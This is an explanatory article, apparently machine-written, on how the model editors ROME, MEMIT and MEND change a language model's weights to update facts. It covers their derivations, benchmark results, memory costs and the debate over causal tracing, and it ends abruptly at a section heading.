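# Gradient-based model editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND): how they work, what they cost in memory, and how they scale

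## What is a model editor, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A model editor is a procedure that changes a trained language model's weights so that the model expresses a given fact. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed afterward. An editor changes a few of the matrices that hold those weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

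Most work on model editing uses three editors as reference points. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which trains a second, smaller network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact at a time into one matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classes ROME and MEMIT as locate-then-edit methods, because they first identify the parameters thought to store a fact and then change those directly. It classes MEND as meta-learning. Other methods leave the weights unchanged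 and keep corrections in an outside memory or in the prompt.

### One outdated fact

The MEMIT paper gives "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" as an example of a common fact that a large model can recall. This was true in 2022, but John Ternus took over on 1 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). A model with older training data will still name Cook as CEO.

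The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on corrected text. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining as common in practice but expensive and unreliable. For a large model, the cost can be prohibitive, and it is hard to justify just to correct one name.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small amount of new data, takes far less compute than retraining the model. But with a single example it tends to overfit, because the weights move to fit that one sentence and little constrains how the model handles others. Mitchell and colleagues report that this happens even with a limit on how far the weights can move. Mixing in the original training data protects unrelated answers better, but in their experiments the correction still failed to carry over to rephrasings, and the method needs permanent access to the training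 set.

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make an edit carry over to rephrasings or leave similar subjects alone, but not both. They fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on false statements. The new answer became more probable than the old one in every case, and in 96.6% of rephrasings. But on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the right answer remained more probable only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. When they limited how far each weight could move from its old value, the figure for similar subjects rose to 78.6%, but the figure for rephrasings fell to 47.9%.

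Researchers now dispute how much of this is due to fine-tuning itself. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes the problem to a flawed training pipeline that works through the edits depth-first, whereas ordinary fine-tuning works breadth-first. It finds fine-tuning competitive once the pipeline is fixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, compares targeted editing with constrained fine-tuning on models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly left to right. It finds that targeted edits carry over to paraphrases substantially better when damage to unrelated knowledge is roughly equal. The old case against fine-tuning is probably too strong in general, though it holds up for the constrained version.

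### Where in the network an edit goes

All three editors work on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds two contributions to the hidden state $h$ of token $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $l$ numbers the blocks. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each token separately:

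$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised input, $W_{fc}$ widens it, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and $W_{proj}$, the down-projection matrix, returns the result to the width of the hidden state. Many newer models add a third matrix. The inner width is typically four times the outer one, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). With hidden width $d$, the MLP layer in each block therefore has about $8d^2$ weights, or two-thirds of the block's total, compared with $4d^2$ for attention.

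Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave a reason why facts might be stored in the feed-forward layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they proposed that each inner neuron acts as one memory cell. Its incoming weights form a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights form a value that favours certain next words. Graduate students examined the text fragments that most activated each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers more often concerned a topic.

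ROME and MEMIT also use the terms "key" and "value", but with different meanings. The key $k$ is the whole vector that enters the down-projection matrix, and the value $v$ is the whole vector that comes out, so $v = W_{proj}k$. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) The matrix then acts as a linear associative memory, in which one multiplication maps a key that stands for "Apple" to a value that carries properties of Apple. Editing a fact means making the same key return a different value. Geva and colleagues' own data lend this reading some support, since a layer seems to retrieve information with many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

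### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

To change an answer, an editor needs a measure of how wrong the present answer is. This is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer:

$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model gives "John Ternus" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number in the model, how fast the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

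Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients. A forward pass runs the prompt through the network and yields the loss. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input, one layer at a time, by the chain rule of calculus. Take a matrix $W$ that receives a vector $u$ and returns $Wu$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to the matrix is

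$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

The formula shows why backpropagation needs so much memory. The program computes $u$ in the forward pass but $\delta$ only in the backward pass, after every later layer has run, so it has to store $u$ in the meantime. MEND's published algorithm has an explicit step that caches it. The program must also store the inputs to nonlinear functions, because the slopes of those functions depend on them. These intermediate results are called activations. A program that only generates text can discard most of them as it goes, but one that needs gradients must keep them in GPU memory, the fast but fixed-size memory of the graphics processor, which also has to hold the weights. The MEMIT experiments on GPT-J needed a 48 GB card.

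### Rank

The product $\delta u^\top$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. For a prompt of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens.

Low rank saves a great deal of space. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, with a hidden width of 1,024, a down-projection matrix has about 4.2 million entries, but 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. Low rank also suits local edits. Suppose an editor adds $ab^\top$ to $W$. Then for any key $k$,

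$$(W + ab^\top)k = Wk + a\,(b^\top k)$$

Every output shifts in the same direction $a$, by an amount that depends on how well the key matches $b$. With a good choice of $b$, the shift is large for the key that stands for Apple and close to zero for most others. Much of the difference between editors is in how they choose $a$ and $b$.

### What counts as a good edit

An example edit in the MEMIT paper changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Researchers judge such edits on three main measures, which have a confusing variety of names.

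| Measure | Example prompt | Desired answer | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: the edited prompt gives the new answer | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball | reliability |
| Generalisation: a rephrased prompt gives the new answer | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | baseball | generality, paraphrase score |
| Specificity: prompts about other subjects keep their old answers | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball | locality, neighbourhood score |

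Mitchell and colleagues also report "edit success" (ES), which averages accuracy over the edited prompt and its rephrasings and so combines efficacy with generalisation. The ROME and MEMIT papers use ES for efficacy alone, so their ES scores are not comparable with those of Mitchell and colleagues.

The scoring rules differ as well. Under the stricter rule, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable output. Under the looser one, the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one, so an edit can succeed even if a third answer is more probable than both. For specificity, Yao and colleagues count how many unrelated predictions stay the same, while Mitchell and colleagues measure how much the whole distribution of predictions changes.

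The ROME and MEMIT papers combine the three measures in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The fine-tuned GPT-J described above scored 100%, 96.6% and 10.3%, which gives a harmonic mean of 25.5 and an ordinary average of 69. Both papers also track fluency, because an edited model sometimes degenerates into repeating "baseball baseball baseball".

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most test cases come from two datasets. The first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned (1958), a rephrased version of that question, and an unrelated question to check specificity. The specificity check is weak because an edit is unlikely to affect the model's answer to a randomly chosen question. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning lowered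 zsRE specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%.

Meng and colleagues built the second dataset, CounterFact, to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to insert. The model initially gives these facts a low probability, so an editor's score isn't inflated by answers the model would have given anyway. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University changes from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record also has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about subjects that share the original answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also based in Ankara. Damage from an edit is most likely to show up in these neighbourhood prompts. The fine-tuning method that looked almost harmless on zsRE cut specificity on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%.

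Even when an editor scores well on both datasets, it is unclear what has changed inside the model. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-J edited with ROME answered 94.9% of rephrased zsRE questions correctly, but only 37.4% when the question referred to the subject by an alias or synonym. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't change how it completes "Tim Cook is the CEO of", which needs a second edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked edited models to fact-check statements that combined the question with the new answer, and concluded that editing is too aggressive to account for what a prompt means. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists such "superficial editing" among the field's open problems. Efficacy is best read as evidence that the model's output has changed, not that the model can reason from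 the new fact.

### One edit, many edits

The usual test procedure is also easier than real use. Yao and colleagues point out that, by default, researchers make one edit, measure the result and restore the original weights before the next. A deployed model would have to keep its edits. Batch editing writes many facts in a single update. Sequential editing applies each update to a model that already carries the earlier ones, and the final model must still express all of them. Mazzia and colleagues also describe combining the two by applying a sequence of batches.

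Some facts have to be edited sequentially, because their answers change over time and a batch cannot contain two different answers for the same subject and relation. Mitchell and colleagues' running example in 2021 was a model that still named Theresa May as British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson. Andy Burnham, who took office on 20 July 2026, is the seventh holder of the post in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). Anyone who had kept that model current by editing would have rewritten the same fact several times.

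### In what sense these editors are "gradient-based"

The label "gradient-based" covers two different uses of a gradient. ROME freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to find the vector that the chosen MLP layer would have to output for the model to give the new answer. It then calculates the weight change with a closed-form formula, which needs no further search. MEMIT does the same on a larger scale, with one target vector per fact and then a least-squares solution for each of several layers.

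MEND starts from the gradient with respect to the weights themselves, as fine-tuning does. It passes the gradient's two factors, $u$ and $\delta$, through the trained hypernetwork, which returns a modified pair whose product becomes the edit. Editing takes one gradient and one transformation, with no search, though training the hypernetwork beforehand takes many steps of gradient descent. All three methods still need a backward pass through the model, and therefore GPU memory for its activations.

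## How does ROME write one fact into one weight matrix?

ROME changes one down-projection matrix, in the same layer for every fact. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, that is layer 18. Meng and colleagues chose it with the help of causal tracing, an experiment that measures how much each internal state of a network contributes to a correct factual answer. To make an edit, ROME computes a key for the subject, finds a value that produces the new answer, and inserts the pair into the matrix.

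### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. Little information about the subject survives, so the probability of "Seattle" drops. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the program puts back the clean run's hidden state at one token in one layer and lets the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state must carry much of the information behind the answer.

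With $o$ as the correct answer, the experiment yields two numbers:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{clean}(o) - P_{corrupted}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{restored}(o) - P_{corrupted}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The clean model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise reduced this by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 points, almost half of the loss, with the peak at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

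A hidden state mixes contributions from attention and from the MLP layers, so the researchers also restored each kind separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, and restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing. The experiment therefore points to a band of layers centred roughly on layer 18.

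A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a hidden state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well, in which case changing one matrix should be enough to edit a fact.

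Some facts are exceptions to these averages. When GPT-2 XL predicts the developer of Windows Media Player, the token that matters most is "Windows", and when it predicts the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly matters. ROME uses the last token of the name even in these cases.

### The key

The key is the vector that enters the down-projection matrix at the last token of the subject. It varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over several short prefixes $x_j$ that the model itself generates:

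$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and $k(\cdot)$ is the input to the matrix at the subject's last token. The paper's main text lists 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix lists 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Averaging over prefixes helps a little. Without them, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding longer prefixes made almost no difference.

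Random prefixes may not prepare an edit well enough for real conversations. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested MEMIT, which averages over prefixes in a similar way to ROME, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 90.9% of the time when the prompt stood alone, but 72.7% of the time when the prompt followed a sentence containing a word related to the old answer. If an edit changed someone's sport from basketball to soccer, for example, that sentence might mention FIBA, the basketball federation. Park and colleagues raised the 72.7% to 83.1% by using prefixes that contain the subject and the old and new answers, and by penalising differences between the hidden states that different prefixes produce. They did not test ROME itself.

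### The value

ROME next needs the vector $v$ that the MLP layer should output for this subject. It starts a search with all the model's weights frozen. A trial vector $z$ replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token, the model computes its predictions from there, and gradient descent adjusts $z$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

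$P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, and $P$ is the unchanged model's prediction. The first term is small when the new answer $o^*$ is probable after the factual prompt $p$, whichever prefix comes before the prompt. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predictions are for a neutral prompt $p'$ of the form "The Space Needle is a". After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still describe it as a tower. The second term therefore penalises any $z$ that changes what kind of thing the subject is, a failure Meng and colleagues call "essence drift".

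The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05. The resulting $z$ becomes $v$. Since the loss depends on $z$ through all the later layers, each step needs a backward pass through them.

The penalty reduces essence drift but doesn't eliminate it. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL once generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

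### Inserting the pair

The last step is to find a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v$ for the key $k$ and otherwise behaves as much like the old matrix $W$ as possible. Suppose that $W$ already stores many associations. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. ROME solves a least-squares problem with one constraint:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

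The derivation assumes that training left $W$ as the best unconstrained solution. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero then gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

To handle the constraint, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, one for each entry of $v$, and look for the point where the following expression has zero derivative with respect to $W'$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(W'k - v)$$

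This condition is

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$, which nobody could have measured anyway. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$$

$C$ is symmetric. If it is also invertible, multiplying by $C^{-1}$ on the right gives the update:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown. Substituting the update into $W'k = v$ gives $Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top k = v$, and therefore

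$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator is the residual, the gap between the edit's target value and the value the current weights produce. The denominator is a single number. The whole change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

$C$ is the key covariance matrix, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text before the first edit. They can use an average over sampled keys instead of a sum over every key the layer has received, because the scale of $C$ cancels. If $C$ doubles, $C^{-1}k$ halves and $\Lambda$ doubles, so their product stays the same.

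The effect on any other key $k'$ follows directly:

$$(W' - W)\,k' = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The edit changes the output for every key by some fraction of the same residual. This fraction is one for the edited key, and for other keys it depends on their similarity to the edited key, which $C^{-1}$ reweights so that overlap along directions common in ordinary text counts for less. The outputs for subjects with similar keys can still change substantially, which is why CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are a demanding test.

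### A two-dimensional example

Let the old matrix be the identity, and let ordinary keys be much larger along the first axis than along the second:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix returns $(1, 1)$ for this key, so the residual is $(2, 0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k$ is 1.25. Dividing the residual by 1.25 gives $\Lambda = (1.6, 0)$. The change is

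$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the new matrix returns $(1 + 0.4 + 1.6,\ 1) = (3, 1)$, as required.

The key has equal components along both axes, but four-fifths of the change falls on the second, which ordinary text rarely uses. Without $C$, the smallest change that satisfies the constraint would be split evenly between the axes, with a first row of $(1, 1)$. Both changes store the new pair perfectly, but the one computed with $C$ disturbs ordinary outputs less. The average squared disturbance is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$ with $C$ and $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ without it.

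### How large is a rank-one change?

A rank-one change can still be large. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the matrix after a single ROME edit using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match), so the edit had apparently become the largest component of the matrix. Deleting that piece restored the model's original answer in 87% of cases.

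The edit is harder to isolate in newer models. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama 3, where deleting the largest piece restored the original answer about 5% of the time. Youssef and colleagues had to delete the 15 largest pieces to reach 80%. The formula limits the average disturbance to ordinary keys but not the size of the update, and repeated ROME edits can eventually make a model collapse.

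### Results for single edits

On 10,000 zsRE questions, Meng and colleagues measured an efficacy of 99.8% for ROME on GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning reached 99.6%, MEND 75.9%, and KE (Knowledge Editor, an earlier hypernetwork editor) 65.5%. The two hypernetworks were trained on a general text-generation task. Training them on zsRE instead raised MEND to 99.4% and KE to 92.4%, and their edits then carried over to rephrased questions better than ROME's did. ROME, which needed no training on examples of edits, was competitive on this dataset but not clearly the best.

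CounterFact separated the methods much more sharply. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, under the looser scoring rule:

| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
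| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME is the only editor in the table that does well on both generalisation and specificity. Training the hypernetworks on CounterFact made them generalise about as well as ROME, but they also changed the answers for nearly every neighbouring subject. On GPT-J, ROME scored 91.5 overall and MEND 63.2.

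The looser scoring rule makes ROME's generalisation look somewhat better than it is. On the edited prompt, ROME made the new answer 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one on average. The new answer was usually still more probable on rephrasings, but the average margin fell to 62.7 points.

Results were similar for free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. After the same edit with MEND, it described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts after 50 edits by ROME and by constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic fluency measure did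 not detect.

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and did not present it as a practical way to maintain a model. It writes only one fact at a time, in one direction. They did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they warned that an edited model still makes up plausible claims without evidence.

### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. They also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. On average, it generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where the effect measured by causal tracing peaked.

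That agreement between averages doesn't hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing revealed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive.

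Hase and colleagues then tested how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted edit success, measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages need care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But the researchers found the same thing with scores for rephrasings and neighbouring subjects, on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with a different method of localisation. They also changed the task, for instance by having the editor erase or strengthen a fact. Across all these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of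 the variance.

To explain why an edit can work in a layer where the fact isn't stored, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle layers. Information builds up across the layers, and a strong enough change in one can override what the others contribute.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific mechanism. The key typically has four times as many entries as the value, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of key space have no effect on the matrix's output. The keys for two subjects can differ along these dimensions without affecting the rest of the network. A rank-one edit can connect that difference to an output direction that changes the answer, opening what the paper calls a dormant pathway. ROME's formula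 allows this because it uses the old weights only through $Wk$, and its derivation doesn't require $W$ to have held the old fact.

This weakens ROME's value as evidence about where facts are stored more than its value as an editor. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens.

Where an edit is made may matter more when it has to do more than change the output for a familiar prompt. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide. They found that editing the components it selects often did no better than updating the whole model. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they instead trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's hidden states, and edited the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply.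 These layers add the sport to the representation of the athlete.

Edits there held up better when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions. The old facts were also harder to bring back by retraining the model on half of them. The result held across two Gemma models and Llama 3, but the edits were made by fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ROME would benefit in the same way.

Another possible weakness of tracing is that the noise may push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, avoided noise by swapping one subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan. They mainly studied Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor separate MLP layers. The last subject token again stood out in the early and middle layers. ROME worked at many of those layers, much as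 Hase and colleagues had seen in transformers, but for two of the three matrices Sen Sharma and colleagues edited, generalisation dropped after about layer 43.

### How newer work chooses the layer

Recent results make tracing look even less suitable for choosing a layer for each fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but an editor that followed the trace would store the same fact in a different layer depending on the wording.

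Choosing the best layer for each fact doesn't improve editing much either. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact with R-ROME, a variant of ROME that handles the averaged key more consistently. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each fact gave 100% efficacy, and the best single layer for all facts gave 98.7%. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where it reached 7.6 points for Gemma 3 12B. The best layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports a similar result for edits made in English and tested in other languages. For Hindi, the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 4 to 24 depending on the fact, but choosing the best layer for each fact in hindsight reduced the mismatch between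 the languages only from 0.895 to 0.801.

The practical problem is then to find one good layer per model without trying them all. Datta and colleagues propose a score built from gradients. For each layer $L$, with weights $\theta_L$, they compute the gradient of the loss for the old answer $o$ and for the new answer $o^*$, and add up the products over a sample of prompts $p$:

$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_{p} \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(p, o)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(p, o^*)$$

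The method picks the layer with the highest score. It was 30 to more than 60 times faster than trying every layer. On GPT-2 XL it beat tracing in nearly every comparison, though the average gain in overall score was only about 2%. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random.

Other researchers measure editing success directly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with a sweep over edit layers in two models. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing had suggested. The study therefore relied on the sweep.

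Researchers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a range of neighbouring layers for each model, and notes that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14, so layers chosen for a base model may not suit its chat version. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies tracing to rules instead of single facts. In GPT-J, the tracing effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked instances, so the method edits the two groups of layers separately. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) drops tracing and, for each fact, edits the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the input, along with its two neighbours.

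## How does MEMIT write thousands of facts at once?

Like ROME, MEMIT treats the down-projection matrix as an associative memory, but it inserts a whole batch of keys and values in one calculation. ROME's formula can insert only one new pair. To insert more, Meng and colleagues looked for the matrix with the smallest total error over old and new associations together, without requiring it to return each new value exactly. MEMIT also edits several neighbouring layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) instead of one.

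### The batch update

Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values that a layer already stores, and let the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix $W'$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|W'K - V\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives the normal equations of this least-squares problem:

$$W'(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top$$

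As in the derivation of ROME, the assumption is that training left the old matrix $W$ as the best fit to the old pairs, so that $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Write $W' = W + \Delta$ and subtract this equation from the one above. The old values $V_0$ drop out:

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = (V - WK)K^\top$$

With $R = V - WK$ for the residuals, one column per fact, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, the update is

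$$\Delta = RK^\top(C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

Nobody has a list of the keys that a layer learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from the keys that ordinary text produces:

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

The expectation is the key covariance matrix $C$ that ROME also uses. For GPT-J, it is estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The factor $\lambda$ is a new hyperparameter. Since $K_0K_0^\top$ is a sum over all the old keys, $\lambda$ stands in for their number. Setting it to 15,000, the value for GPT-J, assumes that the layer already holds 15,000 typical associations, each with the same weight as one new fact.

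The scale of $C$ cancels in ROME but affects MEMIT's edits. When Meng and colleagues increased $\lambda$, which sets this scale, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalisation fell. The harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

### The difference from ROME

A little algebra puts the update into a form that is easier to compare with ROME's. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

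$$(I + K^\top C_0^{-1}K)\,K^\top = K^\top C_0^{-1}(C_0 + KK^\top)$$

Moving the two bracketed matrices to opposite sides gives

$$\Delta = R\,(I + K^\top C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}$$

For a single fact, $K$ is one column $k$, and the matrix to invert is a single number:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top C_0^{-1}}{1 + k^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

This is ROME's update with 1 added to the denominator. ROME moves the output all the way from the old value to the new one, while this update moves it only $q/(1+q)$ of the way, where $q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$.

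In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the old output was $(1, 1)$, the target was $(3, 1)$ and $q$ was 1.25. With $C_0 = C$, MEMIT moves the output 1.25/2.25, or about 56%, of the way to the target, to roughly $(2.11, 1)$, but the average squared disturbance to ordinary outputs falls from 3.2 to about 0.99. Making $C_0$ ten times larger protects old outputs further, but the new output is then only about $(1.22, 1)$.

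The toy value of $q$ is close to what GPT-J's settings give for ordinary keys. The average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ over the text used to estimate $C$ always equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives an average $q$ of about 1.1. Unusual keys, such as those for rarely mentioned subjects, probably have a larger $q$ and end up closer to their targets.

### A target hidden state for each fact

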